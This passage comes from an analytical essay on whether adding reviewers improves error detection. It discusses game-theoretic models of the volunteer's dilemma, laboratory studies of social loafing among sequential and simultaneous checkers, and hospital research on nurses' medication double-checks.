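The experiment they cite falls between these positions. Harris and Chaney had experienced inspectors examine electronic assemblies several times. The first inspection found 45% of the defects, and the second and third each found about another 15%, for a total of 75%. Three independent, equally good inspections would have found 83%. The second inspection caught about 27% of the defects that remained, which corresponds to an a of about 39%, between THERP's moderate and high levels. Later inspections found much less, and after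 the sixth there was almost nothing more to find. Swain and Guttmann expected real plants to do worse, because these inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge.

These numbers don't apply if the check is a sham. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque for a bolt and then watch the meter while an assembler tightened it. Instead, the assembler called over an inspector who was a friend, and the inspector asked him what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler told him, then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector rather than the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed that this inspection caught 90% of errors would have underestimated the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

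### The volunteer's dilemma

The amount of skipping has so far been an assumption, but game theory offers a way to work it out if each person weighs the effort of checking against the chance that someone else will check. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, described a game in which any one of several people can provide something that benefits all of them. He connected it with the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had found among bystanders.

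Each of n people decides whether to act at a personal cost c. If at least one acts, everyone receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody acts, nobody receives anything. Each person would therefore rather leave it to someone else, but would act if they knew nobody else would.

Suppose everyone fails to act with the same probability q. A person who acts gets b − c for certain. A person who doesn't gets b unless the other n − 1 people also fail to act, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise everyone would prefer one option. This gives q^(n−1) = c/b, so q is the (n − 1)th root of c/b, the result that Diekmann (1993) states. The chance that nobody acts is q^n, or

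(c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

If acting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 1.7 |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that this chance still rises with the number of players if several people volunteer but only one of them has to do the job. In the table, three people do more than one and a half checks on average, yet 9% of the time they do none. The extra people gain nothing from this, because each can expect b − c, the same as someone who always acts.

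The game in *Let George Do It* rests on strong assumptions: players choose at the same time, one volunteer is enough, and only volunteers bear the burden. The calculation also treats the burden and the benefit as the same for everyone. Reviewers usually work in sequence, but the game can still fit, because the next person can't tell from a signature whether the signer opened the accounts. The benefits fit less well, because a reviewer who expects no consequences may find checking more effort than it is worth to them personally. That reviewer would skip the accounts even when working alone.

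If each check finds only 70% of the errors, checking is worth less to each person, but a second check can still find errors the first missed. The same reasoning applies with c/b replaced by c/(0.7b). If c/b is still 0.2, one person misses 30% of the errors. Two people both find it worthwhile to check every time, and together they miss 9%. Three people miss 15% and five miss 21%, so adding reviewers beyond the second means more errors are missed, though all of these groups still do better than one person. If c/b is 0.3, three people miss 28% and five miss 35%, which is worse than one person alone.

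These results also depend on everyone behaving alike. Diekmann notes that the original game has n other equilibria, in each of which exactly one person acts and the rest rely on that person. These equilibria usually require coordination, which an employer can provide by telling the compliance reviewer to open the accounts. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines a version in which volunteers share the work, so each person's cost falls as more people volunteer. In that version, the chance that someone acts can rise with group size.

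### Can an extra checker make things worse?

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Sagan (2004) argued that adding redundancy to improve security can backfire. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts had urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan gave three reasons why this might make the facilities less secure.

Adding redundancy can cause common-mode error, in which the addition creates a way for the whole system to fail. Institutional Investor recounts two of Sagan's examples. Extra engines make it less likely that an aircraft will lose all its power, but more likely that an engine will explode and bring the aircraft down. Extra guards make it more likely that one of them is an infiltrator. A reviewer who can edit a document poses a milder version of this risk, because they may introduce an error after everyone else has signed.

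Sagan's second reason is social shirking, which is much like social loafing. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe the extra protection will save them. At the insurance company, the author might draft less carefully because two more people will read the report.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards, unlike spare mechanical parts, affect one another's performance. He thought the same problem arises in almost any system where someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

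Swain and Guttmann had already rejected part of this argument, calling it a misconception that operators who know about a later check will become so careless that the plant would be safer without it. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the operator would have to make ten times as many to cancel the benefit, and they knew of no such case in the work they studied. Their argument is convincing for one operator and one good checker, but it is weaker if the checker misses half of the errors, as they assume for a second checker, because the operator then only has to make twice as many.

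Shirking and overcompensation are more dangerous together. Three people who each skip half the figures at random together miss 27.5% of the errors, while one person who checks everything misses 30%. If the drafts then contain 10% more errors because everyone trusts the review, more errors get through than with a single reviewer. If all three people checked every figure, the drafts could contain eleven times as many errors before the company was worse off than with a single reviewer.

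Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas by simulating a simple security system as it gained guards. The results supported two of them. Common-mode errors made the system backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire by itself. The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions about guards, but gives little evidence of how often real organisations reach that point. Yellman's *Redundancy in Designs* (2006) appeared in the journal that had published Sagan's paper, and criticised an earlier article there for overemphasising the pitfalls of redundancy.

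Adding reviewers can therefore reduce protection, but only if everyone cuts back heavily or the extra layers produce new errors. In Cymek's experiments, pairs still found more than people working alone, even when the second person put in less effort. More often, an organisation that pays for three checks probably gets only a little more protection than one check would give, while believing it has the protection of three.

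### Why reliance confirms itself

An organisation could correct that belief if it could see how well each layer was working. But the usual evidence is the number of errors that later reviewers report, which depends on how hard they look. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 50 wrong figures. If the author finds 70% of them, 15 remain. A manager who also finds 70% then reports 10 or 11, and four or five reach the compliance reviewer. Now suppose the author and the manager each skip half the figures, so each finds only 35% of the errors. The author leaves 32 or 33, the manager reports about 11, and 21 reach the compliance reviewer. The manager reports almost the same number in both cases, although more than four times as many errors remain in the second.

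If the manager stops looking altogether, the number falls to zero. The author then appears to the manager never to make mistakes, and the compliance reviewer also sees that the manager never sends anything back. Each can point to a growing record of clean reports as a reason to check less.

A clean record is evidence of careful work only if someone checked for errors. Suppose the manager doesn't know whether the author leaves a wrong figure in 1% of reports or in 5%. If the manager checks 50 reports, with a 70% chance of catching each error, the chance of finding nothing is about 70% with the careful author and 17% with the careless one, so a clean record is about four times as likely with the careful author. If the manager never opens the accounts, finding nothing is certain with either author, so the 50 clean reports give no evidence of which one wrote them.

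A good first check can make even a conscientious second reviewer less effective, because it leaves fewer errors to find. Cymek describes a well-established finding that people miss a larger share of targets, such as tumours or weapons in luggage, when those targets are rare. In the example above, an author who finds 70% of the errors cuts them from 50 to 15 in 1,000 reports. The manager may then find fewer than 70% of the remaining errors, without having decided to rely on anyone.

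A missed check is also hard to notice. Nakata points out that if finishing a task is the cue for checking it, someone who forgets the task will also forget the check. Nobody will notice unless a second check covers the first, and then the second needs covering too. Checklists with yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness. The right answer is nearly always yes, so people come to expect it and may tick the box without looking.

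Errors that cause damage later should expose weak checks, but only if someone asks why the checks failed. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) describe a safety review at a British nuclear operator where two-person checks had become superficial and staff believed that someone else would spot any errors. They found that people across high-hazard industries trust such checks despite a lack of evidence that they work. They argue that managers tend to see checking as simple and to blame failures on competence or culture, and that inadequate investigations can reinforce this view. A manager who knew how many errors there were to find, for instance because someone had planted them, could count how many the checks caught instead of judging the checks by the absence of complaints.

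## Laboratory experiments on people who check one another's work

Researchers can measure how much a partner changes a person's checking by giving the same task to people working alone and to people who believe they have a partner. In some of these experiments two people watch the same process at the same time, and in others one person checks after another, as the three reviewers at the insurance company do. The partner is often imaginary, or only a set of results the researchers wrote in advance.

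### Two people monitoring at the same time

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 and 2001 that two-person crews in simulated flights noticed no more failures of an automated aid than individuals did. They didn't measure how often anyone checked the aid, so each crew member may have checked less than a person working alone, or both may have overlooked the same things.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured checking directly. Thirty-six people, all but one students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room for 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals by mental arithmetic, changed coolant by opening and closing valves, and monitored an automated system that reported the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. To verify a report, they had to click on two readings. If they clicked on nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared.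 Some participants did all three tasks alone. Others met a partner who they believed would monitor the same chambers from the next desk, and they learned that only the pair's joint result would count.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, while those with a partner fully checked 85, a quarter fewer. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if having a partner made no difference). The gap widened during the session because people with partners checked slightly less over time and people working alone checked slightly more.

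In pairs, at least one partner checked 125 of the 144 reports, compared with 112 for people working alone. The difference was not significant (p = 0.18), and most of it came in the first eight minutes. Two people who each checked 112 reports at random would together have covered about 137, so by that measure the second person added about half of what they could have. The automated system never failed, so the experiment could not measure how many errors people would have caught.

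Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants did several tasks at once, including monitoring automation that sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team score made significantly fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Their combined result was no better than one person's.

A 25% loss does not by itself cancel the benefit of a partner. If a person working alone finds 70% of the failures, a 25% loss lowers that to 52.5%, but two people who each find that many independently would together find 77%. The pair finds fewer than one person working alone only if that person finds more than about 89%. So the solo workers must have been close to perfect, or the partners must have missed the same failures, or the experiments were too small to reveal a modest advantage. The first is a serious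 possibility in this kind of task, because a single diligent person can verify almost every report.

The most useful result came from a third group, who also shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment. Individually, they checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than people working alone. Manzey, Boehme and Schöbel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, had earlier found that expecting individual feedback reduced the loss, but people working alone in that study checked so thoroughly that a pair could hardly have done better.

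Nobody in these groups received feedback during the task, so feedback cannot have helped by telling them what they were missing. They must have done better because they expected someone to see their individual results. Lack of time or skill cannot explain the loss, since people with the same tasks and training kept up their checks when they expected feedback. Social loafing fits best of the competing explanations because it predicts a large recovery once people are identifiable. The recovery also fits the ETTO principle if people achieved it by neglecting their arithmetic or their valves.

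People also respond to what they believe about their partner. In a 2011 experiment by Marold, participants who heard that their partner might be slacking put more effort into monitoring to make up for it. Psychologists call this social compensation.

### One person checking after another

Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, ran one of the first experiments on checking in sequence. Student participants checked transcripts containing 12 planted errors. Each worked alone or with another student, a faculty member, a computer, or both a faculty member and a student. These partners came either before or after the participant. The researchers also varied whether anyone could trace the results to an individual.

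Participants who thought they were working with a reliable partner made more mistakes than those who worked alone or with a less reliable one. People who came after a highly reliable checker, but not those who came after a less reliable one, spent less time and missed more errors. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a partner can strengthen or obscure a person's sense of accountability, and that accountability increases both accuracy and time spent. If the students took the faculty member to be the reliable partner, some may have been deferring to rank rather than saving effort.

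Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied the question with people learning to inspect materials. Non-destructive testing means looking for flaws inside a component without cutting it open, for example with ultrasound. Her participants examined twenty ultrasound images from a copper canister for spent nuclear fuel. The images contained 37 signals strong enough to report, and participants had to find each one and measure its size.

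Bertović's first experiment tested the person who goes first. Twenty-nine people, 23 of them trainees, did the task twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing that a partner would repeat the task after them. She expected them to try less hard when they believed a partner would follow, but there was no significant difference in how many signals they found or how accurately they measured them.

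This test is weaker than it sounds because people missed only about one of the 37 signals in both conditions, which left little room for a partner to affect detection. There was more room for an effect on measurement, where people made five errors on average when they worked alone and six when they expected a partner. Bertović also points out that doing the same task twice within an hour or two may have led people to approach it the same way both times, regardless of the instructions.

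In her second experiment, 55 people, again mostly trainees, checked a report supposedly written by another inspector. Bertović told some of them that this inspector had years of experience and told the others nothing about the inspector. The report omitted three signals, gave the wrong size for eight and included two that did not exist. It had more errors than she intended because the reference data supplied by industry contained mistakes.

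The inspector's reputation made no detectable difference. Participants in both groups rated their own work above their partner's, apparently because they could see how poor the report was. They found most of what it had missed and removed false alarms, but their own reports contained as many wrong sizes as the one they had checked. Bertović interprets the improvement as social compensation, but she cannot show that anyone tried harder than usual, because no comparison group did the same checking under other conditions and almost anyone would improve a report with 13 errors. There is stronger evidence that participants were influenced more by the work they could see than by what they had heard about their partner.

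Cymek and Manzey (2022), in *Sequential human redundancy*, separated the effect of knowing that someone else has checked from the effect of seeing what they found, which the earlier experiments had not done. Participants did three tasks at once in another simulated chemical plant, and one of the tasks was quality control. Some did the quality control alone, and others did it as the first or second member of a pair. The check was blinded in one experiment, while in the other the second person saw the ratings of a partner scripted to be highly reliable.

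Cymek reports that neither member of a blinded pair reduced their effort. In the non-blinded experiment, the second person checked substantially less and found fewer defects than people working alone, while the first person did not reduce their effort. Both kinds of pair still checked more of the products and found more defects than individuals did.

The second checkers did not put the effort they saved into the other task, for which they alone were responsible. This counts against the idea that they were moving attention from a reliable source to something that needed it more, which is how Merritt and colleagues describe complacency. It also suggests that they weren't short of time. Hollnagel counts saved mental effort as a gain in efficiency, so the ETTO principle is consistent with the result, but social loafing predicts it more directly.

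### The simulated mammograms

In 2024 Cymek asked whether the same thing would happen to people with only one task, such as radiologists reading breast scans. She had participants search grey, noisy images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and ignore the letter F, which stood for harmless tissue that looks similar. The images were blurred, and participants sharpened a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it.

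This gave Cymek two measures of effort, the share of each image that a person uncovered and the time they spent on it. She needed both because a person can save effort by rushing over the whole image or by searching only part of it carefully. Four images appeared at once, and the frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink 12 seconds later. Participants could keep searching after that, but Cymek had asked them to avoid pink frames as far as possible, which put them under slight time pressure.

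Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80. One image in ten contained a target, and each block had nine targets in all. Participants assigned to pairs logged in together, and the second inspector waited about eight minutes, supposedly for the first images to arrive, but the computers were not connected. Cymek formed the team scores afterwards by combining the results of people who had believed they were working together.

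#### Blinded checks

The first experiment had usable data from 60 participants: 20 who worked alone, 19 first inspectors and 21 second inspectors. Both inspectors knew that Cymek would evaluate only their joint performance. Social loafing should be strongest when people do identical tasks and share a score, as these inspectors did.

She found no sign of it. People in all three groups uncovered between 87% and 90% of each image and took similar amounts of time. Those working alone found an average of 3.58 of the nine targets per block, first inspectors 4.47 and second inspectors 4.10, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Both groups of inspectors answered near the bottom of a seven-point scale when asked whether they had occasionally relied on their partner to get a short rest.

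Together the pairs found 6.38 of the nine targets (71%), significantly more than the 3.58 (40%) that one person found. Cymek notes that this slightly exceeds the 65% she would expect from two independent people who each performed like the solo workers. That comparison slightly overstates how well the pairs did, because their members happened to do better individually than the solo workers. At the members' own detection rates, two independent people would have found about 73%. The pairs fell slightly short of that, as one would expect if some targets were harder than others for everybody.

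#### Non-blinded checks

In the second experiment, 57 people did the same task in three groups of 19. First inspectors now knew that their marks would go to a partner. Second inspectors saw marks already on the images and could remove them or add their own. These marks came from a script in which the supposed partner found every target and made no false marks in the first three blocks, then missed all nine targets in the last block. Cymek intended this to resemble a good colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

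| | Working alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 98.5% |
| Targets found in the last block, of nine | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| False alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

Second inspectors spent 21% less time per image than first inspectors, a significant difference (p = 0.007). Most of the gap came from the first inspectors, who spent 17% more time than people working alone, while second inspectors spent only 8% less. Neither difference from working alone was significant, although the first inspectors' came close (p = 0.072), so the experiment does not establish that second inspectors slacked off.

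The three groups did not differ significantly in how much of the image they uncovered, or in how many targets they found in the last block, the only one in which the second inspectors had anything left to find. Second inspectors made significantly fewer false alarms than either of the other groups, fewer than one for every two sessions. A person who sees that a colleague has already marked the suspicious places may want stronger evidence before adding another mark. The same caution could make them dismiss a real target, but with nine targets and 19 people in each group, Cymek had little chance of detecting a small effect like this.

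Cymek had expected second inspectors to reduce their effort gradually as they learned to trust their partner. Instead, their time per image stayed roughly constant across the four blocks, while the other groups sped up. They seem to have used a quicker kind of check from the start. That fits the checked-earlier rule better than complacency, because a person can apply the rule from the first image, before seeing how reliable the partner is. In the last block, when the partner's marks stopped, the second inspectors if anything uncovered slightly more of each image, and Cymek thinks they had probably noticed that the partner was missing targets.

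Some second inspectors may have known that they were doing less. They agreed less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone (5.18 against 6.12 out of seven), although this difference also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Cymek suggests that the change came from a deliberate strategy or a different understanding of the job, rather than an unconscious effect of being in a team. The answers only weakly support this explanation, since all three groups gave the same average rating when asked whether they had put in maximum effort.

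### Earlier checks and later checks

The experiments support Hollnagel's two rules unequally. Support for the checked-earlier rule is moderate and conditional. People who followed a reliable checker did less in Conte and Jacobs's experiment and in Cymek and Manzey's non-blinded one. In Cymek's mammogram task, the second inspectors were quicker than the first but not reliably quicker than people working alone. Bertović's participants could see that the earlier check was poor, and they corrected much of it.

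Blinding matters more than the rule's wording suggests. Second inspectors in both blinded experiments knew that someone had gone before them, yet they worked as hard as people on their own. Effort seems to fall when people see that the earlier work is good. At the insurance company, the compliance reviewer sees two approvals but no record of what either colleague checked. No experiment described here tests a second person who sees a verdict without the evidence for it. The closest is Cymek and Manzey's, where the second person saw quality ratings and had to examine all the readings to verify a rating.

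Having other tasks to do may also matter. The large drop in effort occurred among people with three tasks, and the small, uncertain drop among people with one. Cymek considers workload a likely reason but notes that the two studies differed in other ways. For instance, the partner marked the exact spot on the image in the mammogram task but raised only a general alert about a product in the chemical plant task.

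Support for the checked-later rule is weak. Five experiments (Bertović's first, both of Cymek and Manzey's, and both of Cymek's) compared people who expected a later check with people who worked alone, and none found a reduction in effort or detection. In the mammogram task, the first inspectors tended to spend longer on their work when the next person would see it. They may have thought of the second inspector as someone who would judge their work rather than someone who would catch their mistakes. An author who expects a manager to read a report closely has a similar reason to take care, but loses it on learning that the manager reads only summaries.

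These findings do not rule out the checked-later rule. Cymek chose her sample size to detect large differences between groups, so her experiment could easily have missed a one-tenth cut in effort caused by a later check. The first inspectors also could not see what the second ones did. In an office, people discover over months that a colleague downstream catches their mistakes, so they have a reason to rely on that colleague that the participants lacked.

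In the experiments on simultaneous monitoring, partners checked substantially less even though they could not see each other's findings, but blinded partners working in sequence did not. Having several tasks at once does not explain the difference, because Cymek and Manzey's blinded participants had several tasks too. One possible reason is that a single person could check the automated system almost perfectly, which made a partner's contribution feel unnecessary, whereas people searching a noisy image for a faint letter know that they are missing some. No experiment has tested this explanation by changing only the difficulty of the task or only the timing of the two checks.

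### When two people find more than one

Pairs found more than people working alone in all four experiments by Cymek, alone or with Manzey, in which one person checked after the other. These included two in which the second checker could see a reliable partner's results. When pairs monitored at the same time, they did better than people working alone only if they expected individual feedback.

A systematic review by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine quantitative studies from outside health care, most of them of fair quality. Two concerned aviation, three concerned chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. Cymek's mammogram experiments appeared the following year.

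The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in how much one person misses. Someone searching the simulated mammograms missed more than half of the targets, which left plenty for a partner to find. Someone verifying an automated system can get nearly everything right alone, so even a conscientious partner adds little, and a small experiment will often fail to detect the improvement. Failing to find an advantage is also not the same as having evidence that there is none. In the 2016 experiment, pairs covered 11% more reports than individuals, but the study had 36 people and so probably only about nine pairs.

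In the blinded mammogram experiment, two people found 78% more targets than one, but they took about 93% more time and raised nearly twice as many false alarms. In the non-blinded experiment, they raised nearly three times as many false alarms as one person did. False alarms were rare, at three or four in 320 images, but in a hospital each might mean another test for a healthy patient.

Cymek also did not compare a pair with one person who had twice as long. Her participants could have kept searching after the frame turned pink. They uncovered nearly 90% of each image but missed most of the targets, so they must have moved the sharpening tool over many of the missed letters too quickly. A single inspector with 15 seconds per image might have closed some of the gap between one inspector and two, and an organisation deciding whether to pay for a second reviewer would want to know how much.

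How a pair divides the work also affects accuracy. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs whose members checked independently identified these trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information. Interruptions had no detectable effect. This is the largest of the experiments, but it doesn't show how either kind of double-checking compares with one careful person.

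Its result fits the evidence on blinding, though Cymek's mammogram experiments give less reason to prefer one arrangement over the other. In the last block, her blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and her non-blinded pairs found 67%. In the non-blinded experiment, the first inspectors' extra effort roughly made up for the second inspectors' less thorough checking.

That balance may not hold outside the laboratory, because the members of the non-blinded pairs never worked together. Cymek combined the marks of real first inspectors, who found just under half of the targets, with those of second inspectors who had seen a scripted partner's perfect work. A second inspector who received a real participant's marks would have had many missed targets to find from the start, and might have worked harder, as people do when they can see that a partner is weak. They might equally have found too few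 of the missed targets to realise that the partner was weak.

### Students, strangers and short sessions

Most participants in these experiments were students or trainees in their twenties. They worked for between half an hour and two hours, usually with a partner they had never met, and missing a target had no consequences for anyone. Some of these conditions probably make people check more than they would at work, and others less.

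Being watched is likely to make people more careful. Bertović describes an earlier study in which highly experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally finish much sooner. They told the researchers they were afraid their superiors would judge them on the results. Once they were sure their results would remain anonymous, they worked much as they did on the job. Bertović kept her own participants anonymous to avoid exaggerating this pressure. But inspectors sign their reports at work, so her experiment removed a pressure that might keep real inspectors careful.

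Short sessions probably understate how much people rely on others. An hour gives people little time to build the kind of record that persuaded the saw operator, and participants who are new to a task may still find it interesting. Errors were also more common than in real work. In Cymek's task, one image in ten contained a target, compared with three to five cancers in every 1,000 women screened. Finding something every few minutes gives a second inspector a reason to keep looking, which most second reviewers don't have.

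Familiarity could make people check one another's work more carefully or less. Bertović's participants took part alongside classmates and colleagues, and she suggests that they may have worked hard out of loyalty to the group. But colleagues also know who is careful. She cites a 1986 survey in which 66% of inspectors thought they were unlikely to find a flaw that another inspector had missed. People who start with that belief have less reason to look than a student who has just been paired with a stranger.

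The largest gap is that these sequential experiments tested one position at a time. A second inspector responded to a script, and a first inspector to the idea of a later inspector. Nobody could learn that a real partner had begun to rely on them, and no sequence included a middle inspector, who could rely on both an earlier and a later check. The experiments can therefore show whether each rule changes one person's behaviour, but not how one person's reduced effort combines with another's.

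## Observation of double-checking in hospitals and clinics

Nurses check one another's work for years, whereas the laboratory volunteers worked for an hour or two, often with a stranger or a fictitious partner. In many hospitals, a second nurse must verify a medicine before the first gives it to the patient. Researchers have observed this routine more closely than any other kind of layered review.

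Double-checking is unusually easy to observe in hospitals. A large hospital gives more than a thousand doses a day, and the nurses check them in the open, where an observer can record each step. Researchers can also compare the dose with the written prescription to find errors that both nurses missed. At the insurance company, an observer could watch the manager all afternoon without learning whether the manager had compared any figures with the accounts.

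### Independent and primed checks

Hospitals call a second check independent when it is blinded, meaning that the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse supplies some of the answer. A nurse interviewed for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* described a typical primed check, in which a colleague holds up a bottle, says that it is paracetamol and that they want 3 ml, and the second nurse says yes or no.

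The second nurse may still notice that the bottle contains something else or that the syringe holds 5 ml. But if the doctor prescribed 2 ml, or prescribed the drug for a different child, the second nurse can't discover this without opening the chart.

Some nurses don't know what their hospital expects of a double-check. Alsulami and colleagues surveyed nurses at a British children's hospital and received 48 replies. Only 30 of those nurses had seen the written policy on double-checking, and only one of the 35 who defined the practice gave a definition that matched the policy.

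The evidence that priming makes a check worse is more limited than the standard advice suggests. A systematic review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, cites one simulation in which pairs of nurses found planted errors more often when they checked independently. For the broader claim that any priming substantially lowers detection, it cites Swain and Guttmann's nuclear handbook, whose figures were largely expert estimates. In the laboratory, Cymek's blinded pairs found about as many targets as her non-blinded ones. But Cymek's second inspectors could still see the whole image, whereas a nurse who checks a syringe against a colleague's words never sees the prescription.

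### A children's hospital in Sydney

The most detailed observations in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review by Zhao and colleagues, come from Westbrook and colleagues. In 2016 their seven observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as the nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how the second nurse checked it. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared the observations with the patients' charts to find errors.

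Hospital policy required an independent second check for most medicines and set out the steps in a flow chart. Nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check for lower-risk medicines such as creams, vitamins and oral antibiotics.

| | Second check compulsory | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent second check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed second check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
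| Incomplete check or none | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds of an error with a second check, relative to without | 0.89 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.21) | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |

Nurses met the compulsory policy's definition of a check only one time in a hundred, although an auditor counting completed checks would have found that they followed the policy more than nine times in ten. They knew that someone was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

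Compulsory checks had no detectable effect on errors, and each took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that this cost the hospital about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. But the comparison depends on the 231 doses without a complete second check, and the confidence interval includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. The result also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because nurses made only 36 of them.

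Some errors may also have happened too late for a second nurse to catch. Westbrook and colleagues counted mistakes such as running an infusion at the wrong speed, which a nurse can make after a colleague has approved the syringe. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 Swiss nurses for *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, and 32% agreed that most errors happen just before the patient receives the drug, after all the double-checks.

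The results for optional checks are more encouraging. Nurses asked for these checks more often when they had less than two years' experience and when they were not multitasking. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help because of a doubt gets a better check than one who needs a signature. Or the nurses who asked may already have been more careful or less rushed. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for 13 characteristics of the nurses, patients and circumstances, but had no measure of how careful a nurse was.

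### Do second checks reduce errors elsewhere?

Koyama and colleagues looked for quantitative studies published up to October 2018 and found 13. They rated only three as good, and one of those measured how often nurses checked but not whether checking helped. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

In the first of the two good studies that compared error rates, observers in a Finnish hospital recorded 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so other differences between the doses or the nurses may partly explain the lower odds.

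The second was the simulation, by Douglass and colleagues, in which 43 pairs of nurses treated a mannequin. A third of the pairs who had to double-check noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% of those who did not. All the double-checking pairs noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. Koyama and colleagues class this study as showing no significant association, which is fair for the wrong dose but too harsh for the wrong drug. With groups of 21 and 22 pairs, a gap as large as the one for the wrong drug would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. A better reason for caution is that the double-checking group handled insulin and the other group a sedative, so nurses may have been more careful because the drug was insulin.

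The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for older patients. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, so the second nurse prevented about one error per 1,160 doses. Westbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that single-checking on a geriatric ward would save 17 nurse-hours per 1,000 doses. At that rate, preventing one error takes about 20 nurse-hours.

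That figure may be much too high, because the trial found errors through charts and incident reports. Observers in Sydney counted more than 700 errors per 1,000 doses when checks were compulsory. The two hospitals used different drugs and definitions, but the trial must also have missed many errors that an observer would have seen.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on preventing medication errors, disputed the review's conclusion in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019). It argued that all seven studies that tested for an effect found fewer errors with double-checking. That count gives the same weight to very unequal evidence. One of the seven found four reported errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. In another, nine of ten errors reached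 the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 when one nurse checked.

ISMP recommends a small number of independent checks for the most dangerous drugs and procedures, because nurses who must check everything don't have time to do it properly. This is plausible, but the observations do not clearly support it. In Sydney, second checks were associated with fewer errors only for the lower-risk medicines, where nurses decided for themselves when to ask for one.

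*Medical error in neonatal units* reports a survey of 89 Italian units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. If selective checking caused the extra errors, it would have to be worse than no checking at all. More probably, the units differed in other ways, including how readily staff reported their mistakes.

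Studies based on paperwork can also make double-checking look better than it is. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro, 260 of which nurses had stamped as double-checked. At least one dose was missing from 4% of the stamped prescriptions and 14% of the others. The researchers say double-checking prevented 30% of omissions, but their ratio of 0.30 means that omissions were 70% less common in the stamped prescriptions.

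The stamp may not have caused any of that difference. Machado and colleagues counted a dose as omitted if nobody had ticked it off, or if someone had circled it without giving a reason. A nurse who was careless with paperwork could therefore give every dose but leave out both the stamp and a tick. The study would count the unticked dose as omitted, which would make double-checking look more effective than it was.

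### Signatures and completed checks

People may leave out most of a double-check even when they know an assessor is watching. *Opioid Room of Horrors* (Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues, 2025) describes a training exercise in the geriatric department of Lausanne University Hospital, where staff must independently double-check every opioid. Eighty-six pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants and physicians prepared morphine for a mannequin in a room with planted errors and hazards. Two assessors scored the double-check on seven items: the patient, drug, dose, route and time, whether the pair went back to the original prescription and drug, and whether they spoke clearly and aloud.

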